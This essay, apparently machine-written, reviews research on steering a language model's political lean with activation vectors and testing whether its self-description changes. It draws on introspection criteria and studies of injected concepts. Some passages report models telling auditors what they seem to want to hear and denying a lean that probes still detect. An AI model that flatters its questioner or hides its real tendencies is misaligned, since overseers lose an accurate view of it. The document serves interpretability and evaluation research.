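# Steering a language model's political lean and testing whether its self-description follows

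## What the experiment asks

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, partway through the model's computation. The model's training and the user's text stay the same. Political steering uses this technique to push a model's answers on public questions to the left or the right. Several research groups have shown that it can work, but they have paid much less attention to what the steered model then says about its own politics.

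In one trial, a researcher makes a vector from samples of conservative and liberal text. Without the vector, a model asked about higher taxes on the rich goes through both sides and comes down mildly in favour. With the vector added, it answers the same question by warning about lost investment and government waste. The researcher then asks, "Where do you stand politically?" The model replies that it leans conservative, although it normally replies that, as an AI, it has no political views.

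The exchange is invented, but its first half is based on real work. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Tam then pushed the model along that direction on 150 prompts about contested issues such as taxes. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model wrote about equitable coverage for every American when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. Tam did not then ask the model where it stood politically. The second half of the experiment adds that question, and it is hard to work out what the reply would prove.

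### Tokens, layers and vectors

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it, and the list's final state determines the next token. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models toward several values at once, describes the residual stream this way. The numbers at any one point are the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Nobody assigned those numbers a meaning, but a property such as "this sounds Republican" tends to show up as a pattern across many of them.

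Researchers treat such a pattern as a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a steering vector points in that direction. If h stands for the activations at a chosen layer and v for the vector, steering replaces h with h + αv. The number α sets the strength of the push, and flipping its sign turns a push to the right into a push to the left. The dose is the size of the push relative to the normal size of the activations. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the remaining layers then process the altered activations and produce different probabilities for the next token. Repeating the addition at each token extends its effect to the whole answer. A common way to compute v is to average the activations on each of two contrasting sets of examples and subtract one average from the other.

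A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score, written h·w. A high score might mean Republican and a low one Democratic. Tam's probe at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.945, which means that given one random tweet from each party, it scores the Republican one higher about 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the same model which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4% of the time. These figures measure different things, many tweets carry no party signal, and the probe was trained on labelled examples. Still, the gap suggests that a fair amount of the political information inside the model does not reach its answers.

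*BACH-V* (2026), a study of how models represent human values, makes the point that a direction which reads out a concept can also write it in, so the same direction can often be used both to measure political lean and to steer it. But a probe that reads along this direction at the point of injection cannot show that the model has moved politically. Suppose w has length one and the researcher adds αw to the activations h. The new score is (h + αw)·w = h·w + α, so it rises by exactly α even if the change has no effect on later layers. The researcher therefore needs a reading from a later layer, preferably by a probe trained separately from the vector.

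A changed answer doesn't fully show what the vector did inside the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes steering edits that write a state the model goes on to use in its computation from those that only tilt the later steps toward a certain output. Either kind could lead the model to write a conservative paragraph on taxes.

### Three kinds of lean

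"The model's political lean" can refer to three measurements, and the experiment depends on distinguishing them. The *represented lean* is the position along a political direction that a probe measures in the model's activations. The *expressed lean* is the slant of the model's answers on issues, as judges or questionnaires score it. The *described lean* is what the model writes when someone asks about its own politics. In the opening trial, these are the probe's score, the slant of the paragraph on taxes, and the sentence "I lean conservative".

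Any two of the three leans can agree while the third differs. If steering moves the probe score and the tax answer to the right but the model still answers that it has no political opinions, its described lean has not followed. A similar mismatch occurs without steering. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT, when asked directly, denies holding a political orientation, although questionnaires consistently place it on the left. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a less obvious mismatch in two families of open models. When told to answer as a centrist, the models gave much the same answers as with no role at all, as though their default were the centre, yet their answers to individual propositions put that default on the libertarian left. This second finding is only indirect evidence about self-description, because the models were role-playing, not answering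 a question about themselves.

Suppose the probe indicates a right-leaning model and the model calls itself conservative, but it answers the tax question with an even-handed list of arguments. Its expressed lean then differs from the other two measures. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) documented this kind of gap between a model's internal lean and its answers in *Advising or Convincing?*. They forced six models to pick sides on 220 contested questions, then watched how the same models advised users who had already stated a view. On public policy, one of them, Ministral 14B, followed the user's lean almost perfectly, yet a probe could recover the side Ministral had picked with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. Another, Muse Glimmer 30B, took a strong position on 73% of policy questions when it had to choose, but stated a view of its own in none of 282 policy replies.

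Steering can produce a similar gap. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B, before and after alignment training, along a feature linked to anti-Biden rhetoric. When given a sentence about federal diversity programmes to complete, the earlier version produced "a joke" and the aligned version produced a description of their purpose. The partisan score shifted by the same amount in both. The equal shift follows from the arithmetic above, so it is weak evidence that the aligned model had a hidden view. The result does show how far steering can shift the score without changing the text.

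In the remaining case, the model argues against taxes and calls itself conservative, but the probe reading does not change. An instruction to play a Republican senator might have this effect. This would have to be tested, and the result may well depend on the probe.

That dependence matters because a model can represent a political lean that isn't its own. Tam's probe learned to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones, so it picks up the lean of whatever text the model is processing. That lean could belong to the user or to a senator the model is quoting. Pradhan and colleagues trained their probe on whether a request agreed with the model's own forced choice, which is much closer to the model's own lean, though they concede that the probe may still partly track a general assistant persona. Researchers who use a probe like Tam's in a steering experiment should be slow to conclude that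 a model has misdescribed itself.

### Why change the model instead of only asking it

There is little agreement on the correct answer when an unsteered model is asked where it stands politically. Most models come out left of centre on questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, repeated that finding with 66 models and a Swiss voting questionnaire, then had leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. On the questionnaire, the leading models agreed with the Social Democrats more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, by 4 percentage points, but on the referenda they favoured Die Mitte by 22 points. If such a model described itself as centre-left, the description would match its questionnaire answers but not its referendum votes.

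A model's political answers also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models 500 survey questions on which American partisans differ sharply. When given no information about the asker, the models gave answers closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14 and 43%. The language of the questions also affects the results. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) found that the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, placed one small model on the authoritarian right in Turkish, but placed nearly every model they tested on the libertarian left in English. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation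 of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the size and even the direction of such differences vary with the questionnaire and its version.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the term "political bias" because it implies a distance from neutrality, which nobody has satisfactorily defined. If that is right, we can't simply mark a model's statement "I am politically neutral" as true or false.

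Steering the model avoids much of this problem by replacing a disputed political position with a known change, since the experimenter chooses the vector, layers, tokens and strength. A sham trial, identical except that no vector is added, provides the comparison. The experimenter can then ask whether adding the vector shifts the model's self-description in the expected direction, without having to settle whether the model was centre-left to begin with. The design also lets the researcher test cause and effect, which a correlation between answers and self-descriptions cannot do. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injects known concepts into Anthropic's Claude models for a related reason: conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from plausible invention.

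This advantage is limited because the experimenter knows which vector was added but not what state it produced. At the lowest strength Tam tried, steering the model to the right also made it invent a quotation from a Republican congressman. The vector evidently carried names and a style of speech as well as a political position. If the model's self-description changes after such steering, any of these might be the cause.

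### What would count as introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's report on its own internal state must meet, and much of the later work on injection starts from them.

*Accuracy* requires that the report be true. If the vector has moved the model to the right, "I lean conservative" is accurate. A report can be true of the represented lean but false of the expressed one, so the experimenter has to say beforehand which of them the question is about.

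*Grounding* requires that the report depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. If a model answers "I'm a moderate" whether it is steered left, steered right or not steered at all, its answer is not grounded, even if it is sometimes accurate.

*Internality* rules out self-reports that depend on the model reading its own written output. A model that has just written three paragraphs against tax rises can read them and conclude that it is conservative. That report is accurate and depends on the vector, which shaped the paragraphs, but it fails this condition because any reader of the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion. The opening trial therefore cannot establish internality, because the model answers the tax question before it is asked about its politics. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026),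 which applies Lindsey's conditions to a different injection task, scores only the first token of the reply. Scoring that way would help in the political case only if the model were asked about itself before it was asked about any policy.

*Metacognitive representation* is the most demanding condition. The model must register the state as its own, and the report must come from that recognition. Lindsey illustrates the failure with a model whose neurons someone has stimulated to produce the word "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" because the stimulation favours that word. A political vector could similarly lead the model to complete "Politically, I am" with "conservative". One remedy is to ask a yes-or-no question that the favoured word does not answer, such as whether the model's views have shifted from normal. Lindsey acknowledges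 that this kind of evidence is indirect, and that the experiments do not demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a looser definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, which requires only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the internal state it describes. Their minimal example is a Gemini model that estimated its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from how predictable its text had been. By the same standard, the model that rereads its tax answers is introspecting. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves the term for self-reports that match the model's behaviour and share an internal cause with it.

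The disagreement is partly about what a word means, but it also matters in practice. Someone auditing a model for political slant already has the transcript. If the model worked out its self-description from that transcript, the description may be a useful summary, but it gives the auditor no new access to the model's internals. Internality is therefore worth insisting on when self-descriptions are used for auditing.

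### Four readings of a changed answer

Suppose, then, that the steered model really does say it leans conservative. At least four explanations are open:

- The model has some access to its altered internal state and is reporting it.
- The model has inferred its politics from the answers it has just written, much as a stranger would.
- The vector has made words like "conservative" more likely wherever they fit, including in a sentence about the model itself.
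- The reply is a self-description learned in training, and the vector has merely disturbed the usual script about AI neutrality or set off a different one.

The third of these is what Morris and Plunkett, in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call causal bypassing, where the intervention produces an accurate report by a route that does not pass through the state being reported. This is a particular problem for politics because the vector that shifts the model's position is made from the same vocabulary the model would use to describe that position. The explanations can also combine. For example, a vector might weaken the neutrality script and so let the model infer its position from its earlier answers.

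No published study appears to have run the full political version of this experiment, with all three leans measured and controls for each explanation. The political steering studies mostly measure only the expressed lean. Tam compared completions, and Gurgurov and colleagues gave their steered models the Political Compass Test again. The closest complete design concerns pain. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a "pain" direction into three open models and compared their reports with sham trials and with trials in which a model was given only its own altered text. The models almost never reported the injected pain beyond what that text revealed, although a probe could distinguish the injected pain from sadness nearly every time. This result may not apply to politics, because a model may have quite different trained habits for talking about each subject.

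## How a political direction is found, injected and checked

To push a model to the right, a researcher first needs examples already placed on the political spectrum. Researchers have used politicians with known voting records, essays with ideological labels, and tweets by members of known parties. The choice matters because a vector made from two sets of examples can capture any difference between them. Liberal and conservative texts differ in opinion, but also in subject, style and the people they quote.

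### Lawmakers and their votes

Political scientists measure the ideology of members of Congress with a score called DW-NOMINATE. They calculate it from a record of whether each lawmaker voted yes, voted no or abstained on each bill, using a statistical model to find the positions that best account for those votes. The main dimension runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

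In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for this dimension inside three small open chat models. They took the scores of 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019 to 2021 and gave each model one prompt per politician. The prompt asked for a statement by that person and started the reply with "In 2019," followed by the person's name. They then recorded the activations of the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They trained one probe per head, which came to 1,024 probes for Llama-2-7b-chat alone, since it has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

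Each probe predicts a politician's score y from a head's activations x as θ·x, where θ is a list of weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

sum over politicians of (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term grows with the prediction errors. The second grows with the size of the weights, which discourages the probe from fitting the quirks of individual politicians, and λ sets how heavily this second term counts. The best linear probe on Llama-2, trained on half the politicians, ranked the other half with a correlation of 0.854, where 1 would be a perfect match. A more flexible, non-linear probe reached 0.855, so the linear probe captures about as much. Probes trained on randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

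Party probably accounts for much of the 0.854 correlation. If two parties of equal size had no overlap in their scores, sorting the politicians by party and ordering them randomly within each party would already give a rank correlation of 0.75. The probe does better, so it also picks up some differences within the parties. Kim and colleagues' second test is more reassuring. Without further training, the same probes predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, as the models began writing statements from those outlets. News outlets have no congressional voting scores, so the direction must capture more than memorized scores.

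To steer with these probes, Kim and colleagues replaced x with x + ασθ in the most predictive heads, at every token the model generated. σ is the typical spread of the head's activations, and α is again the strength of the push. The models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues, each beginning with the issue and "I believe that". OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the slant of these statements, after its ratings of a small sample had closely matched those of a politically mixed panel of ten people. The correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.61 in Llama-2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models, Mistral and Vicuna. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and much less reliably on free speech and trust in science.

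In one of the printed examples, Llama-2 was pushed to the right on same-sex marriage. It wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. A judge might reasonably score that statement as conservative, but the rating would hide the contradiction, and the statement is hardly a position that the model could describe accurately.

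### The difference between two averages

A simpler method does without regression. Gurgurov and colleagues ran 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and averaged each head's activations over each set. If a is the conservative average and b the liberal one, the vector is

v = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

Dividing by ‖a − b‖ gives v a length of one. They used probes only to pick the 256 heads (a quarter of the total) that best separated the two sets, then added ασv to each of those heads, with α set to 25. The model's average position on the Political Compass Test moved to the intended side in both directions under all 11 wordings of the instructions.

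Vectors made from English text also moved the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but sometimes the model stopped giving usable answers to many of the test's 62 propositions. When Gurgurov and colleagues pushed the model towards liberal answers in Turkish, it gave no usable answer to about 33 propositions, compared with fewer than one before steering. In Romanian, the conservative push caused the problem, leaving about 26 without a usable answer. With around half the answers missing, the model's new position on the compass means little in these two cases. In English, the number of propositions without a usable answer stayed below two.

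The number α means different things in different studies. In Gurgurov and colleagues' formula, σ is the standard deviation of a head's activations along v, so setting α to 25 moves the activations by 25 standard deviations, much further than ordinary text is likely to move them. In Kim and colleagues' formula, the size of the push also depends on the length of θ. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam set the push at 15 to 30% of the normal size of the activations, which is the easiest version to compare across models.

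### Tweets and the residual stream

Tam used the party of a tweet's author as the label and worked on the whole residual stream instead of single heads. The probe is a logistic regression, which turns the activations h into a probability that the author is a Republican:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

Tam trained a probe at every layer. In the first few layers the probes did little better than chance, but by layer 14 their AUC had passed 0.92 out of 1, and it stayed above that for the rest of the network. Tam steered at layer 18 because the direction is stable there and the change can still affect later layers.

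At that layer, the plain difference of averages reached an AUC of only 0.715, against the trained probe's 0.945. Tam concludes that partisanship takes up more than one dimension. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the probe is also a single direction. A more ordinary explanation is that tweets from the same party vary a great deal for reasons that have little to do with party, such as length and subject. Under simple assumptions, the direction that best separates two groups is C⁻¹(a − b), where a and b are the groups' average activations and C describes how activations vary within each group. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to patterns that vary a lot within a group, which the plain difference doesn't do.

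A better probe does not necessarily make a better steering vector, because some of its weights may only cancel noise, and adding those to the activations might have no political effect. Gurgurov and colleagues chose the difference of averages partly because it had been more effective for steering in earlier work on truthful answers.

Tam's steering of unfinished sentences gave mixed results. Some stances, such as the one on Medicare for All, reversed with the direction of steering. Completions about the minimum wage split in a similar way. The leftward version cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute on gains for low-paid workers, and the rightward version cited the libertarian Cato Institute on costs to families. But steering in either direction produced text against repealing Obamacare, and the sides seemed to swap on adding seats to the Supreme Court. Steering left produced an invented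 warning from Barack Obama against the idea, and steering right produced an argument that a court of thirteen would be constitutional. Tam gives examples of these patterns but does not report how often each occurred.

Tam also tried removing the direction w by replacing h with h − (h·w)w, where w has length one. This sometimes gave neutral text, such as a plain biography of Bernie Sanders. But the sentence about Medicare for All still came out as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Either the model's partisanship extends beyond this one direction, or later layers restore it.

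### Whose lean the vector carries

None of these vectors comes from the model's own opinions. Kim and colleagues asked their models to speak for named politicians, Gurgurov and colleagues gave theirs essays to read, and Tam used tweets labelled by their author's party. Each direction could represent a role, the slant of a text or its author's party, and steering along it might change any of these without changing what the assistant itself would endorse.

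Kim and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that the direction tracks the argument the model is writing at the time. They applied their probe to each token of essays that an unsteered Mistral model wrote about immigration and abortion. The reading turned liberal while the model set out the case for immigration and conservative while it set out the case against. The model's own stance, if it has one, presumably did not change mid-essay.

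Tam suggests instead that the direction holds the model's picture of its user, and that the model reflects that user's politics back. The experiments do not test this, since they involve no users and the labels describe authors. The user and the author are the same person when a user pastes in their own tweet, but a researcher could easily separate them. For example, a user who has said they are conservative could ask for a summary of a liberal senator's speech and then for the model's own view. A probe for the author's lean should read left during the speech, while a probe for the user's lean should read right throughout. Neither result would reveal the assistant's own stance. The closest existing measure of that is Pradhan and colleagues' forced-choice probe.

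Writing style also affects the partisan score. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam broke the partisan direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns, or features, from a large dictionary. The aligned Llama model gave balanced answers to 84 prompts, yet its average partisan score was 0.169, on the Republican side, compared with 0.080 for Republican tweets. One of the features behind this score responds to formal, structured writing with numbered points and cited sources. In the collection of tweets, that style belonged mostly to Republicans, so the probe scores a tidy, even-handed answer as slightly Republican.

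Tam attributes two-thirds of the score to a constant that reflects where congressional tweets fall on the axis. But the tweets average −0.086 for Democrats and 0.080 for Republicans, and no mixture of those two can produce the constant's value of 0.114, so that explanation is hard to reconcile with the data. Whatever the cause, a score of zero on this probe does not mean political neutrality. In a steering experiment, the represented lean should therefore be the score's difference from the sham trial, not the raw score.

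The direction also partly reflects which topics each party likes to talk about. The most partisan features in Tam's first study respond to the tax authority, immigration enforcement and energy on the Republican side, and to voting rights on the Democratic side. Pushing the model along the direction also changes some answers that aren't about policy. Asked for the best places in the US to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy did not change.

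Pairing left-leaning and right-leaning examples on the same topic limits the risk that the vector captures topic instead of political lean. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each, so both sides cover the same events. The drawback is that the vector reflects how GPT-4o portrays left and right.

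### Does alignment training block the push?

Several of these studies use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their results seem to conflict. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam concluded that alignment training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, severs the causal path from partisan directions to the text the model writes. But in *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam had pushed the same aligned model along the full partisan direction and reversed its answer on Medicare for All, which should have been impossible if that path were severed.

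The two studies pushed along different vectors. The later one bases its conclusion on single features, such as the one for anti-Biden rhetoric. At the strongest setting, the policy features moved the partisan score by at most 1.5, while the full direction moved it by 12, so most of each feature push was not along the partisan axis. Alignment training did make a difference, because the model from before that training changed its text under the same feature pushes. But this shows only that the aligned model resists narrow pushes of that size. Tam acknowledges the earlier success with the full direction and describes the model's neutrality as fragile, which fits the evidence better than the idea that training severed the path from political features to the text.

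The format of the prompts may also have differed. Many of the steered outputs in *The Amplifying Mirror* read like pieces of web pages, with newspaper bylines and a podcast blurb. In *The Neutral Mask*, the aligned model answers like an assistant, with a neutral summary of the arguments. If the first study supplied bare text and the second used the chat format, the model may have been acting as an assistant only in the second. This matters for a self-report experiment because the question "Where do you stand politically?" is addressed to the assistant, so the researcher has to show that the vector changes political answers in the chat format.

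Results from Hu and colleagues suggest where the resistance might arise. They used the logit lens, a technique that estimates the word a model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. They asked Mistral-7B about the social impact of taxing the rich to provide for the poor, while steering it to the right. In the later layers the leading word became "negative", but in the last two it changed to "subject", which could be the start of a reply that the question is subjective. The logit lens gives only a rough estimate, but the result suggests that steering can change what happens in most of a model's layers and still end in a neutral reply because of the last few. A learned habit of neutrality could produce the same pattern when the question is about the model itself.

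### Lean has several parts

Hu and colleagues also tested whether one left–right direction is enough by making separate vectors for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. At layer 8 of a Llama 3 model, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing position, pointed almost the same way as the vector for state authority in civil matters, a right-wing one. Their cosine similarity was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 28 it had fallen to −0.17. Injecting the economic vector at layer 8 might therefore make the model more left-wing on taxes but more right-wing on policing, in which case a single label such as "liberal" would not describe it accurately.

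A direction can also affect one political task and not another. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used directions found by Kim and colleagues' method to steer three models on new tasks. In the first, the models judged whether 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama-2 called most of the statements conservative when steered left and most of them liberal when steered right, as if it were judging them relative to its own shifted position. Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite and called more statements liberal when steered left.

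This difference between the models matters for self-description. A vector that makes Llama 3.1 apply the word "liberal" to other people's statements might also make it call itself "liberal". In Llama-2, the same tendency would make the wrong word more likely. Researchers should therefore measure how a vector changes the labels a model gives to other people's text before they interpret the label it gives itself.

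In the second task, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Steering had much weaker effects than in the first task. As liberals, all three models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. As conservatives, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen-2.5 hardly moved, and Llama-2 moved towards Biden when steered right. Zhang suggests that voting and political discourse depend on partly separate directions. A simpler explanation, at least for the liberal role, is that telling a model to answer as a liberal nearly settles the choice of Biden. The result shows that an explicit role can override a steering vector, so a prompt such as "you are a neutral AI assistant", which also assigns a role, might do the same.

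Refusals also make steering results harder to interpret. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, made a steering vector from 874 questions that separate liberal from conservative answers and tested it on 126 others. As the push to the right grew, Gemma-2-9B responded much as intended, giving more conservative answers and hardly ever refusing. Llama-3.1-8B also gave fewer liberal answers, but mostly because it refused more often. If the study had reported only the share of liberal answers, both models would have appeared to move to the right.

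Kabir and colleagues attribute the refusals to a lack of ability, arguing that Llama has a more limited set of political concepts and refuses when pushed beyond them. Their evidence is that an average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. But those counts come from two different sparse autoencoders, and Llama's was built for the model before alignment training, so the difference in autoencoders may explain part of the gap. Llama also refused often when they told it to answer as a conservative without using a vector, which fits a trained reluctance at least as well as a lack of ability.

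### Checks to make before asking about the self

If a vector moves a model's political answers in the chat format, several checks can show whether it has shifted a general lean or something narrower. Researchers should run all of them before asking the model about itself.

**Held-out issues.** The vector should work on issues that weren't used to make it. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-2 neutral facts about two events that came after its training data ended, a law on nuclear energy and the 2023 strike by American car workers. The model praised the strikers' solidarity when steered left and called the strike unnecessary when steered right. It approved of the nuclear law in both cases, citing fairness for poor communities when steered left and national security when steered right. If steering had worked only on the issues used to make the vector, a statement like "I lean conservative"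 would be too broad to count as accurate.

The texts used to build the vector can also overlap with the questions used to score it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which studied a model's appetite for risk, checked the two sets of text for shared words and similar meanings. It then built a separate direction for simply endorsing questionnaire items. That direction had a similarity of at most 0.036 with one of the study's two self-report directions, while the self-report directions had a similarity of 0.58 to 0.77 with each other. A political study could run the same checks with the items of the Political Compass Test.

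A push to the left and an equal push to the right should move the answers in opposite directions from the sham trial. When Zhang asked Llama-2 to rewrite political statements neutrally, the leftward push added phrases such as "systemic oppression", while the rightward push often made the text less fluent. If only one push shifts the answers as expected, the experimenter can't assume that a self-description produced by the other is about politics. If both pushes make the model call itself conservative, the cause is probably disruption or a bias toward that word.

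**Coherence.** Strong steering can damage the model's writing before it changes anything like an opinion. Kim and colleagues found incoherent text when the steering strength α went beyond 30 in either direction, and Zhang found that 30 was already too strong for many of the voting prompts. The experimenter should test a range of strengths and use the smallest that reliably shifts the political answers. They can check whether the model still works normally by asking it general-knowledge questions at the same strength.

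The results should list left-leaning, right-leaning and missing answers (including refusals) separately, for both the policy questions and the question about the model itself. Otherwise readers can mistake a fall in left-leaning answers for a move to the right. If the model stops claiming to be neutral and starts refusing the question about itself, its behaviour has changed, but it hasn't described a lean.

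**Random directions.** Injecting a random vector of the same size as the political one shows how much any disturbance changes the answers. For a fair comparison, the two vectors must also impair the model equally.

Some vectors meant to shift a model's political lean may mainly make it talk about politics. To test for this, the experimenter can average the activations on neutral political texts, such as descriptions of how a bill becomes law, and subtract the average on texts about cooking or sport. If v is the political vector and t is this difference scaled to length one, then v − (v·t)t is v with the topic part removed. Injecting t alone should make the model talk about politics without favouring a side. If it also makes the model say it has political views, part of any change in self-description comes from the topic rather than the lean.

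The last check is of the examples themselves, and a study of another kind of self-description shows why it is needed. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) made a "consciousness" vector from 2,472 examples by subtracting the average activations of replies that denied being conscious from those of replies that affirmed it. It tested candidate vectors on another 624 examples and on a set of questions about what the model attributes to itself. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, applied the same method to the public set of paired replies behind that work. Guan asked the steered models about mental attributes, such as having feelings, and, as a simple control, about plainly false attributes unrelated to the mind, such as holding a passport or a driver's licence.

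In Qwen3.5-9B, switching from subtracting the vector to adding it moved answers about mental attributes by 3.5 points and answers about the false ones by 3.4, on a scale from 0 to 9. The model's general knowledge was unaffected, so ordinary damage to the model does not explain the result. The vector apparently made the model agree that it had almost any attribute. Asking only about mental attributes would not have revealed this. Guan's test was exploratory and does not prove that the original study's vector had the same fault in the models it steered.

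A political vector could easily go wrong in the same way. If the examples contrast "I am a conservative" with "As an AI, I have no political views", the two sides differ both in political lean and in whether the speaker claims to have a property. Contrasting "I am a conservative" with "I am a liberal" removes the second difference. The test questions can also catch the problem. Half the trials ask whether the model is conservative, and half ask whether it is liberal. A rightward push should raise agreement with the first question and lower agreement with the second. If agreement with both rises, or the model also starts to claim to have a passport, the vector is making the model agree with descriptions of itself regardless of their content.

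## The view that a changed self-description is introspection

Suppose a political vector passes these checks, and a model that normally says it has no political views now says it leans conservative. The most generous reading is that the model has some access to its altered state and is reporting it. This reading doesn't require models to have an inner life like ours. Lindsey claims only that some models have a limited and unreliable ability to describe their internal states, and that these descriptions depend on the states themselves rather than on text the model has already written.

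The way these models work makes such access possible. When a model writes a token, its attention heads can draw on results computed at every earlier token and stored in the key-value cache, which holds much more than the words of the conversation. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, an informal account by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues of their own experiments, argues that a model can therefore keep a concept and use it later, even if the concept never affected the text. A political lean could persist in the same way, and the model could draw on it when someone asks about its politics. The evidence that models do anything like this comes from experiments with injected words such as "bread" and "ocean".

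### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey makes a vector for each of 50 words. The vector for "bread" is the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", minus the average for 100 other words. In the trial, the model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so half the time. The model is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model replies.

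In 100 control trials with no vector added, the Claude models then in public use never reported an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the vector was added at the best strength about two-thirds of the way through the network. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right word, and reported an injected thought before or while naming that word.

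This order matters because the "bread" vector makes the model more likely to say "bread", as in Lindsey's "love" example, but has no obvious connection with the idea of an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Morris and Plunkett, who raised the problem of causal bypassing, consider the detection step the strongest existing test against it for this reason. To pass, the model must in effect detect that its activations don't fit the context and answer "yes" on that basis.

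Most trials failed, and some of the failures would be easy to misread in a political experiment. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and then wrote that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the vector had changed the text without producing a report. A politically steered model could similarly deny having any lean in a sentence full of conservative phrases. When Lindsey injected vectors into later layers, the model sometimes reported the injection only after it had begun to write the injected word, so it could have based the report on its own reply. Strong injections could also make the model misdescribe what it was. Under the "vegetables" vector, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

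Lindsey also considered whether the model answers "yes" only because doing so lets it talk about bread. In a variant of the prompt, the model could name any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without answering "yes". Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of trials. The vectors also did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether it is human, although critics have found a general shift toward "yes" in other models.

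For a political version, the researcher would tell the model that half the trials contain an injected political lean, then ask whether it detects one and in which direction. The researcher would look for a "yes" before any partisan word, followed by the correct side. Naming one of two sides correctly is weaker evidence than naming one word out of 50, so testing pushes in both directions matters even more. Lindsey's finding that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns is encouraging, because those nouns included "liberty", "equality", "tradition" and "authority".

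The question "Where do you stand politically?" is probably a harder test, since it gives the model no hint that anyone has changed its activations. Lindsey ran a similar test, asking Opus 4.1 without explanation whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognized the concept.

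Another possibility is that the vector makes the model behave as if it had read the word. This is a concern for political vectors because researchers usually make them from partisan text. Lindsey tested this possibility by injecting a word's vector over an unrelated sentence. In separate trials, the model had to repeat the sentence exactly or name the word it thought of while reading. All the Claude models did both correctly far more often than chance. A political version could use a neutral sentence about how a budget becomes law. If the model repeated the sentence accurately but reported conservative thoughts while reading it, the researcher could be more confident that the model hadn't mistaken the vector for text.

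### Disowning a planted answer

Developers can often write the beginning of a model's reply, and the model then continues as though the words were its own. Using this technique, Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Opus 4.1 usually answered that it was an accident.

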